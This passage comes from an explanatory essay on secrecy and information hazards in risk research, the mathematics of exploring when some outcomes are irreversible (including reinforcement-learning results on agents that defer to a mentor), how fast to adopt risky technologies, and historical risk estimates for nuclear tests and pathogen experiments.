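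Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because other people would learn from its consequences. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme had largely failed, since its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Other people have not learned very much from this, because MIRI had published little of the work, and researchers elsewhere could not see which ideas had failed or judge whether it was right to give them up. MIRI later made policy and communications its top priority, and in 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book for the general public about the danger of superintelligent AI.

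This does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since the problem was very hard and most ambitious research programmes fail. Outsiders also cannot tell whether secrecy did any good, because they do not know whether MIRI found anything that would have been dangerous to publish.

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, tried a rule with more levels. Its internal policy, published that year, sorted information into secret, private and public. Only named individuals would know about a secret project, while the company could share private work with selected outsiders. Conjecture went on to publish some of its research, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became better known for campaigning for limits on advanced AI. Anyone can read Conjecture's rules, so its policy is easier to assess than MIRI's in that respect, but outsiders still can't check how well the company applied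 them.

### What secrecy costs

In 2013 a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They believed none of the existing antitoxins worked against it. To keep it away from terrorists, they asked to publish their papers without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. Far fewer laboratories could then work on a treatment or check whether one was needed. Other laboratories eventually received samples and reported, in a paper printed in 2016, that the toxin was less unusual than the team had thought and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The secrecy delayed the correction of a mistake, and it would have left defenders badly prepared if the original claim had been true.

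Secrecy also forces some researchers in a field to trust others whose work they cannot see. One reader of the article by Rozendal and colleagues had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy research was in private documents at OpenAI and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wasn't sure whether to seek access, push for a public forum or start a separate discussion. He favoured a separate discussion if information hazards allowed, because groups that work in different ways tend to have different blind spots. Anyone in his position might easily repeat work that others had finished, and could not criticise the arguments those others acted on.

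*Democratising Risk*, by the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticises their field more broadly. According to Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Cremer and Kemp consider the approach that long dominated the field elitist and limited in its methods. They want researchers to state their moral commitments openly and let many more people take part. When they first released the paper in 2021, they reported that some colleagues had pressed them not to publish it, partly for fear of losing funding. This is their own account, but it points to a problem with withholding information. The people who decide that an argument is too dangerous to publish may also be the people it embarrasses, and if they keep their reasons secret too, nobody else can tell whether they are preventing harm or protecting themselves.

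Existential-risk researchers may be especially bad at spotting their own mistakes, because they cannot wait for the event to test their predictions. They therefore depend on criticism more than an engineer who can see whether a bridge holds. Some of them want the public to pay for expensive precautions or accept restrictions on research, and it is hard to see why people should agree if they are not allowed to read the arguments.

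The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that the study of existential risk needs more creative science. By this he means research that explores a wide range of hypotheses, including unlikely ones, instead of concentrating on the few that look most promising. Beard and Hobson report his view that scientists' incentives push them towards conservative work instead. Bostrom describes how one such incentive, fear for their reputations, may keep able researchers away from a subject that attracts cranks, leaving important questions unstudied.

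Currie's advice conflicts with the case for holding knowledge back, since researchers who consider more ways for a catastrophe to happen will probably find more that they shouldn't publicise. The conflict is weaker for some subjects, such as volcanoes, because publishing research on them doesn't make an eruption more likely. One chapter in Beard and Hobson's collection maps active volcanoes against important factories and transport routes, and finds that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do damage worldwide. Publishing this seems sensible, although a map of bottlenecks might also interest a saboteur. Publishing research on storing food or restarting industry after a disaster also seems sensible, because it helps whatever the cause.

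### Giving some people access

Lewis and colleagues want more options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as checking the identity of people who ask for a result or not pointing out how someone could misuse it. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who classify the ways sharing biological information can go wrong, observe that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

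Software security researchers have worked like this for years. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company that made the program, gives it perhaps 90 days to write a fix, and then publishes. Defenders get a head start, and the deadline stops the company from hiding the flaw forever. The method suits software because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Nobody can protect human bodies that quickly, so a biologist may gain nothing by waiting 90 days to publish.

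Biologists can use the method when the weakness is in software. Researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations found that AI-designed proteins could slip past the programs that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They told the manufacturers confidentially and helped improve the programs before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025. They left the most sensitive data out of the article. A nonprofit in Geneva holds those data and checks who is asking and why before releasing any. Other scientists can therefore test the claims, which they could not do at first with the botulinum toxin.

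Under the framework that RAND published in the same month, researchers answer a few questions about possible hazards when they write the proposal, complete a second assessment within eight weeks of starting work, and repeat both when they finish. They score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales and combine the scores in a grid. Low-risk projects go ahead freely, teams on riskier ones may have to leave out methods or data, and in rare cases the institution stops the work. Independent reviewers check the assessments. Assessing hazards from the proposal stage follows the advice of Lewis and colleagues, and most harmless projects should pass quickly. But the scores will often be guesses, and RAND acknowledges that the system relies heavily on institutions regulating themselves.

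AI companies can control access more finely than journals can, because a model can answer the same question differently for different users. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people who verify their identity use its models for defensive security work the models might otherwise refuse. A company can also withdraw this access later, which a journal cannot do once people have read a paper. The company loses that control if someone steals the model, or if a rival releases an equally capable one for anybody to download.

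All of these schemes depend on the people inside them. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not settle the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone who would have passed almost any check on his credentials. Even a trustworthy group can keep a finding secret only until someone outside it publishes the same thing. Critics made this point when a team described how it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

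## What exploration is worth when one outcome is final

People who withhold a finding have judged that releasing it would do more harm than good. They can also ask whether running the trial that would produce the finding would do more harm than good, and they can answer part of that question with simple arithmetic. The answer changes a great deal if one possible result would end all further trials.

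### Ten trials of a technology that may be dangerous

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is safe, trials do no harm. If it is dangerous, each full trial has a 20% chance of ending everything. People run ten full trials and survive them all. A dangerous technology would get through ten trials only 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the survivors can lower their estimated chance that the technology is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%.

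Before they started, the ten trials carried an 8.9% chance of ruin, even though the result looks like a success. The survivors' estimate leaves out that risk because nobody makes an estimate in the cases that end in ruin. The trials also did not make the technology safer. Averaged over all cases, including those that end in ruin, the chance that it is dangerous is still 10%.

In this case, the information from a trial is worth nothing, because the only result that would persuade people to stop would leave no one alive to act on it. Each trial they survive makes the technology look a little better, so anyone who thought the first trial worth running will also run the next.

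Now suppose the same fault has a 20% chance of showing up in each small trial, where people can survive it. Ten small trials catch 89% of dangerous technologies, as with the ten pesticide fields. If people abandon whatever fails, the chance that they end up using a dangerous technology falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

Suppose the technology is worth 100 if it is safe, but if it is dangerous, using it eventually causes a catastrophe that loses 2,000. Adopting it untested has an expected value of 90 − 200 = −110, so people should reject it and get 0. Running ten small trials first raises the expected value to about 90 − 21 = 69. If the catastrophe would lose 10,000, the expected value after ten small trials is still −17, but another ten raise it to about 78. Higher stakes therefore require more small trials, but not an impossible number, because every ten cut the remaining danger about ninefold.

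If the fault never shows at small scale, however, the estimate stays at 10% no matter how many trials are clean. If only half of all dangerous technologies show their fault in small trials, ten clean trials lower the estimate to 5.8%, and further clean trials can't lower it below about 5.3%.

### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists studied a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. A government that floods a wild valley to build a dam cannot get the valley back, but it may later learn how much the valley was worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues leaving the valley alone for now. The missing amount is called the quasi-option value. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible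 commitment.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the idea in two periods. The government can build now or leave the valley alone. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still build in the second period, and by then it will know what the valley is worth. The quasi-option value (QOV) is

QOV = V_L(0) − V_P(0).

The zero means the government does not build in the first period. V_L(0) is the expected value of waiting if the government will learn the truth before it decides again, and V_P(0) is the expected value of waiting if it will learn nothing more before then.

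In an invented example, a dam earns 10 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to gain 40 or to lose 30, and it loses if the valley turns out to be precious. Building now is worth 10 + 20 − 15 = 15 on average. If the government waits and learns nothing, it will build later and earn 5 on average. If it waits and learns whether the valley is precious, it will build only if the valley is not, and earn 20 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 20 − 5 = 15.

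Under Traeger's rule, the government should build now only if the net present value of doing so is greater than the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is what the chance to build later is worth without any new knowledge. Here that means comparing 15 with 15 + 5 = 20, so the government should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. (Finance has its own "option value", which measures how much the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice. In this example it is only 5.)

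The result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it would build now and remove the dam in the bad case, for an expected value of 30. If it would learn nothing by waiting, building now would be worth 15 and waiting only 5.

Quasi-option value does not become enormous when the possible loss is human extinction. If the dam's bad outcome were a loss of 3,000 instead of 30, ordinary expected value would already rule out building now. A government that expected to learn nothing would never build and gain nothing, while one that expected to learn the truth could still expect 20. The quasi-option value would be 20, which is the gain from keeping the project available in case it proves safe. So when the stakes are very high, quasi-option value is a reason to avoid a permanent ban as well as a hasty start.

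Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that lost benefits may be as permanent as costs. Heart patients who died before doctors adopted streptokinase, for example, could not benefit from the later evidence. The formula also assumes that people will learn more while they wait, which is false if they can learn only by using the technology.

### Why trying everything is fatal

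In these examples people could decide to stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what happens to a learner that can never stop exploring. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't initially know how its world works.

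Researchers in this field often assume that the world is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. No mistake is then permanent, so the agent can try everything and make up its losses later. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption is more misleading than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically if some are not.

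Their theorem applies to agents with a certain guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world with computable probabilities, it eventually does as well as possible. In symbols, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on.

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the discounted future reward the agent can expect from its policy π, and V*(h) is what the best possible policy could expect from the same point. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these two values shrinks to zero only on average over time. Even the strong guarantee is quite modest, because it compares the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a pit no policy could get it out of still counts as optimal.

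The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. Roughly, an event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance of success.

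If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated, and compare it to a mental hospital keeping pens away from patients who might harm themselves. An advanced agent that could find no way to harm itself would have lost many other abilities too.

The proof depends on a guarantee that the agent cannot meet safely. Suppose the agent has eaten a strange mushroom five times without benefit and decides never to eat another. Its observations are compatible with a world in which the sixth mushroom brings perfect rewards forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent cannot stop at five or, by the same argument, at any other number. (The No Heaven Assumption matters because an agent that already received nearly perfect rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring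 the mushroom.) The agent therefore has to keep trying every plan of limited length, including the dangerous ones. If one plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

Researchers have designed agents with these guarantees. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq has the strong guarantee as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. The theorem implies that Inq's exploration would eventually destroy or incapacitate it in a world where destruction remains possible.

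An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer outweighs the likely loss. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives either nothing or, from some unknown time on, 1. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe action from then on, even though this may be wrong and the agent would never find out.

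People live with the same kind of ignorance. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem shows that nobody can have both a guarantee of eventually finding the best course in every possible world and a good chance of surviving in a dangerous one. It doesn't predict when a disaster would happen, and it applies equally to a plan that kills one time in five and one that kills one time in a billion. It is therefore a good reason to leave some things untried forever, but people can't use it to identify which ones.

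### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent named Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. When exploring would teach it enough, Mentee lets the mentor choose the action and watches. Otherwise it does whatever it currently believes will bring the most reward. Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so it asks for help less and less often. They prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

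Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor or any of the three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

The mentor does not need to be good at the task, but it must be safe. A human mentor might avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is deadly. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer to let the mentor choose the exploratory actions, instead of letting the agent choose while the mentor vetoes whatever looks dangerous. But Mentee is safe only while it explores, because when it acts on its own beliefs, it may wrongly generalise from what it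 has seen and walk into a trap.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why a learner needs some kind of help. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it can only guess, however clever it is.

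Their own agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has met before. They measure its regret, which is how much less reward it can expect than the mentor would from the same starting point. This is a stricter test than asymptotic optimality, because regret includes all the reward an agent loses after falling into a trap. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

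The proof relies on "local generalization", the assumption that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Progress can also be extremely slow when situations differ in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on total regret grows with the number of steps T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the guaranteed average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The agent may do much better in practice, but nobody has proved that it will.

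If there is no mentor, an agent can refuse to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, lets it choose between following a baseline policy and doing nothing. Many learning algorithms are optimistic about untried actions so that they explore, but Plaut's is pessimistic. It learns only when it can rule out a catastrophic mistake, which mostly means in fairly familiar situations. This works if doing nothing is safe, as it may be for a factory robot but not for a car in fast traffic.

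All of these methods bring in knowledge or safety from elsewhere. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot because surgeons have learned what kills people, partly from the deaths of earlier patients. Nobody has that kind of experience with a technology that is new to everyone, so human advisers may notice some of its dangers but are still exploring it themselves.

### How fast to adopt a technology that might bring disaster

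Economists have asked a similar question about societies, which can adopt a technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

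A sector should switch when its gain from doing so exceeds

μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster,

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As μ falls, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption therefore starts slowly and usually speeds up later.

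In their illustration, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that switch get stuck. Under their formula for updating beliefs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

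In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay loses relatively little. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

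In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objected that delay looks good in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because learning requires only time. They do assume that a disaster arrives, and that people learn about it, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

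Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If no learning were possible, a planner should adopt fully when the chance of harm is below 25% and otherwise not at all. With learning, Gans's model gives these shares for the first period:

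| Chance that the technology is harmful | Harm shows only in use, adoption reversible | Harm shows only in use, adoption irreversible | Laboratory finds half of harms, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 20% and 27%, the planner's answer depends heavily on how people learn about the harm, even when adoption is irreversible. Waiting is better if a laboratory can find it, but some early adoption is worthwhile if only use can reveal it, even at 27%, where the first period brings an expected loss. At 30%, adopting early to learn is worthwhile only if people can reverse the adoption.

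Gans mainly considers harms from which a society can recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The planner in his model sees the harm at the end of the first period and can keep it from spreading further. If the harm were the end of civilisation, learning by use would lose its advantage, as it did in the ten full trials. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. This recommendation is close to the staged approach.

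Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption can also mislead people in the opposite direction. If a disaster becomes likely only once most of the economy uses a technology, twenty years without one among a few cautious users is weak evidence that the technology is safe. A planner who followed their rule would grow more confident every year, then speed up adoption just as a disaster became likely. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might raise the risk or help people learn, and they leave experimentation to later work.

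### Learning by using and by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology both as they scale it up and as time passes at a given scale. Some harms, such as those of leaded petrol, appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough, so a brief large trial or a long small one could miss them. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the firm in charge is more eager to do it than is best for society because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

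A regulator can provably do well with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Even if the regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or how it learns, no other policy gives a better worst-case result. The firm may go more slowly than the cap, and will if it has private reasons to fear bad news. Since the firm cares less about the danger than society does, anything that makes the firm cautious is a good reason for society to be cautious too. If there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway.

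This is a strong argument for a cap that changes with the evidence, but it does not determine how high the cap should be. The regulator still has to estimate the benefits and harms at each scale and how much a small increase would reveal. If a small increase would reveal nothing and a large one might be fatal, it could be best to allow no increase.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for AI safety research with an equally long one later. Stronger models may help researchers learn faster, and lessons from weak models may lose their value as capabilities grow. But waiting leaves people less protected from the models that come in between.

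Suppose an early pause produces 8 units of useful knowledge, and each step up in capability halves the amount that is still useful. After three steps, only 1 unit is left. A pause at that point would prepare people better for the newest model if it produced more than 1 unit, but they would have lacked the 4 and 2 units that the early pause would have given them at the previous two steps. If knowledge instead keeps its full value and researchers learn at a constant rate, the early pause is best.

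## Whether dangerous experiments stay within their bounds: nuclear tests and pathogen research

The models above take the probability of disaster as given. Physicists and biologists who planned dangerous experiments had to estimate it themselves, usually with no earlier disaster to base the estimate on. Some of their estimates held up and others were badly wrong.

### Trinity and the fear of burning the air

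In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that such a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the worry that the heat of the explosion would make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium, releasing enough energy to make the surrounding air or water fuse too. Physicists also worried about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

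A wood fire spreads because each burning piece gives off enough heat to light the next. A nuclear fire could spread through air only if each heated region gained energy from nuclear reactions faster than it lost energy. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that at high enough energies every collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a deliberately high figure. Very hot air also loses energy, because its free electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes.

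They found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was smallest at slightly over 100 billion degrees, where losses would be about 1.6 times gains. A fission bomb reaches roughly a thousandth of that temperature. To heat even a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 100 billion degrees, a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

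Popular accounts, including Hackaday's, often date the written report to about six months before the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, but a notice from the Polish physics institute IF PAN dates it to April 1946, nine months after the test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists already knew that the atmosphere could not ignite when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. But the work was secret, so nobody outside the project could check the calculation, even though everyone's life might have depended on it.

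The report called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The novelist Pearl Buck later wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Probably no one could have calculated the chance that precisely.

The Trinity test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere, but its fallout spread beyond the test site, over ranches and villages. The army had not warned the residents and did not evacuate them. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout may have caused several hundred cancers. Congress extended federal compensation to people in New Mexico in 2025.

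### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the designers expected a yield of about five or six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

The designers misjudged the fuel. About 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would contribute to the explosion. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they treated as nearly inert, but fast neutrons from the explosion broke it up too and produced much more fuel for fusion. The designers understood nuclear physics in general but had left an important reaction out of their model of this bomb.

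The wind carried radioactive coral dust east over inhabited islands. On Rongelap, about a hundred miles away, it fell like snow, and children played in it. The Americans took about two days to evacuate the islanders, many of whom had burns and lost their hair. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid tumours. The fallout also reached American servicemen on another atoll and 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which had been outside the announced danger zone. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Doctors have disagreed about how much the radiation itself contributed to his death, since he also had hepatitis.

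For the bomb designers, this was trial and error working normally. They saw the failure at once, survived it, found the cause, corrected their predictions for later tests and greatly enlarged the danger zone. The people of Rongelap, who had never agreed to the experiment, suffered most of the harm. The safety zone failed because of the unexpectedly high yield and the wind together. The planners had drawn it for a smaller explosion, so containment depended on the same calculation that turned out to be wrong.

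### How far to trust a tiny probability

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Bravo as one of its main examples to show that good scientists can make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far greater than one in a billion.

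Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The first term covers the cases in which the argument is sound, and the second those in which it is flawed (¬A means "not A"). The report provides only P(X | A). In Ord and colleagues' example, P(X | A) is one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are each one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

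An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Calculation errors are more ordinary, such as the one that lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

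The same problem arose with particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Moon or visible stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, anyone still able to do the study would be on a planet that happened to survive, and would see much the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom filled the gap with another argument that put the risk below one in a trillion, so the flaw experts had missed had not hidden any danger.

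Extremely small figures are the most vulnerable to this objection. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. At that level, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists have misunderstood something.

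Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If there is no plausible mechanism, they say, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They admit that their own argument could be mistaken, but even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

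A harder problem is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the safety argument fails. In the example above, changing that figure from one in a thousand to one in a million brings the overall risk back down to about two in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that a particular experiment is dangerous, but it does show that refining a calculation which already gives one in a billion is mostly wasted effort, and that people should look for a second, independent argument instead. The analysis of black holes at the Geneva collider did this. It argued first that any black holes would evaporate. It then argued that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the cosmic-ray evidence of safety would apply to them. Finally, it argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers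 can still see.

By this standard the atmosphere calculation was better than the Bravo one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger from every uncertain quantity. Bravo's designers set an uncertain contribution close to zero, so any mistake about it could only make the explosion larger than predicted. Bravo's yield was at least two and a half times what they expected. An error of that size would have wiped out the atmosphere calculation's safety margin of 1.6, but the margin was that thin only at temperatures no bomb could reach.

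### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in three places in northern China at almost the same time and then spread around the world. It caused mostly mild illness and mainly affected people under about 26. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, explain that the virus was almost identical to strains that had circulated around 1950, so many older people were already immune. They compared one of its surface proteins with that of the closest older strains and found only four differences among 566 amino acids. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been kept frozen for most of the intervening years.

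There are three main explanations for how the influenza virus got out. A deliberate attack is possible, since the Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, but there is little evidence that the programme seriously pursued influenza. A laboratory worker may have caught the virus by accident. Researchers may also have given it to people on purpose, either in a vaccine that they had not weakened enough or to test another vaccine.

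Rozo and Gronvall favour the vaccine explanation. Chinese and Soviet scientists were testing live influenza vaccines during those years, and an outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in H1N1. Many samples of the 1977 virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of strains weakened for vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, also told a colleague privately that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1. A single laboratory accident would not easily explain why the virus appeared in three places at once. In 1978 the World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident, but it did so largely because the laboratories said they had not been working with the virus.

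Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, describe the outbreak as an accidental release during laboratory activities, though they too suspect a poorly weakened vaccine strain. They count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. They use "laboratory leak" broadly enough to include a 1955 batch of polio vaccine that contained live virus, which doctors injected into children.

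Rozo and Gronvall conclude that the 1977 flu epidemic has little relevance to modern experiments, partly because laboratories then lacked today's safeguards. That is a good reason not to use it to estimate how often a modern high-security laboratory will leak. But it is still the best evidence that research or vaccine development can start a worldwide epidemic. The vaccine explanation changes only which step went wrong. If Chu was right, the virus escaped from a vaccine trial with several thousand subjects into a world population of four billion.

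### Two estimates that differ by a factor of forty million

Since the late 1990s, the bird flu virus H5N1 has killed around half of people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the groups wanted to identify genetic changes that public health officials could watch for in wild viruses. People often call such work "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

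Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the expected number of deaths from these experiments. American records showed four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest safety level, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In influenza models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak nobody could control. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

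Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the smallest possible pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their low estimate of 2,000.) They presented the calculation as an illustration of the method and listed reasons why the result might be too high or too low.

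In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) redid the calculation for his own laboratory. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten because his staff handle the virus in airtight cabinets, work in pairs when they handle animals and have extensive training, though he admitted that nobody had measured how much these precautions help. He then cut the remainder by 65% for vaccination and by another 80% for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs.

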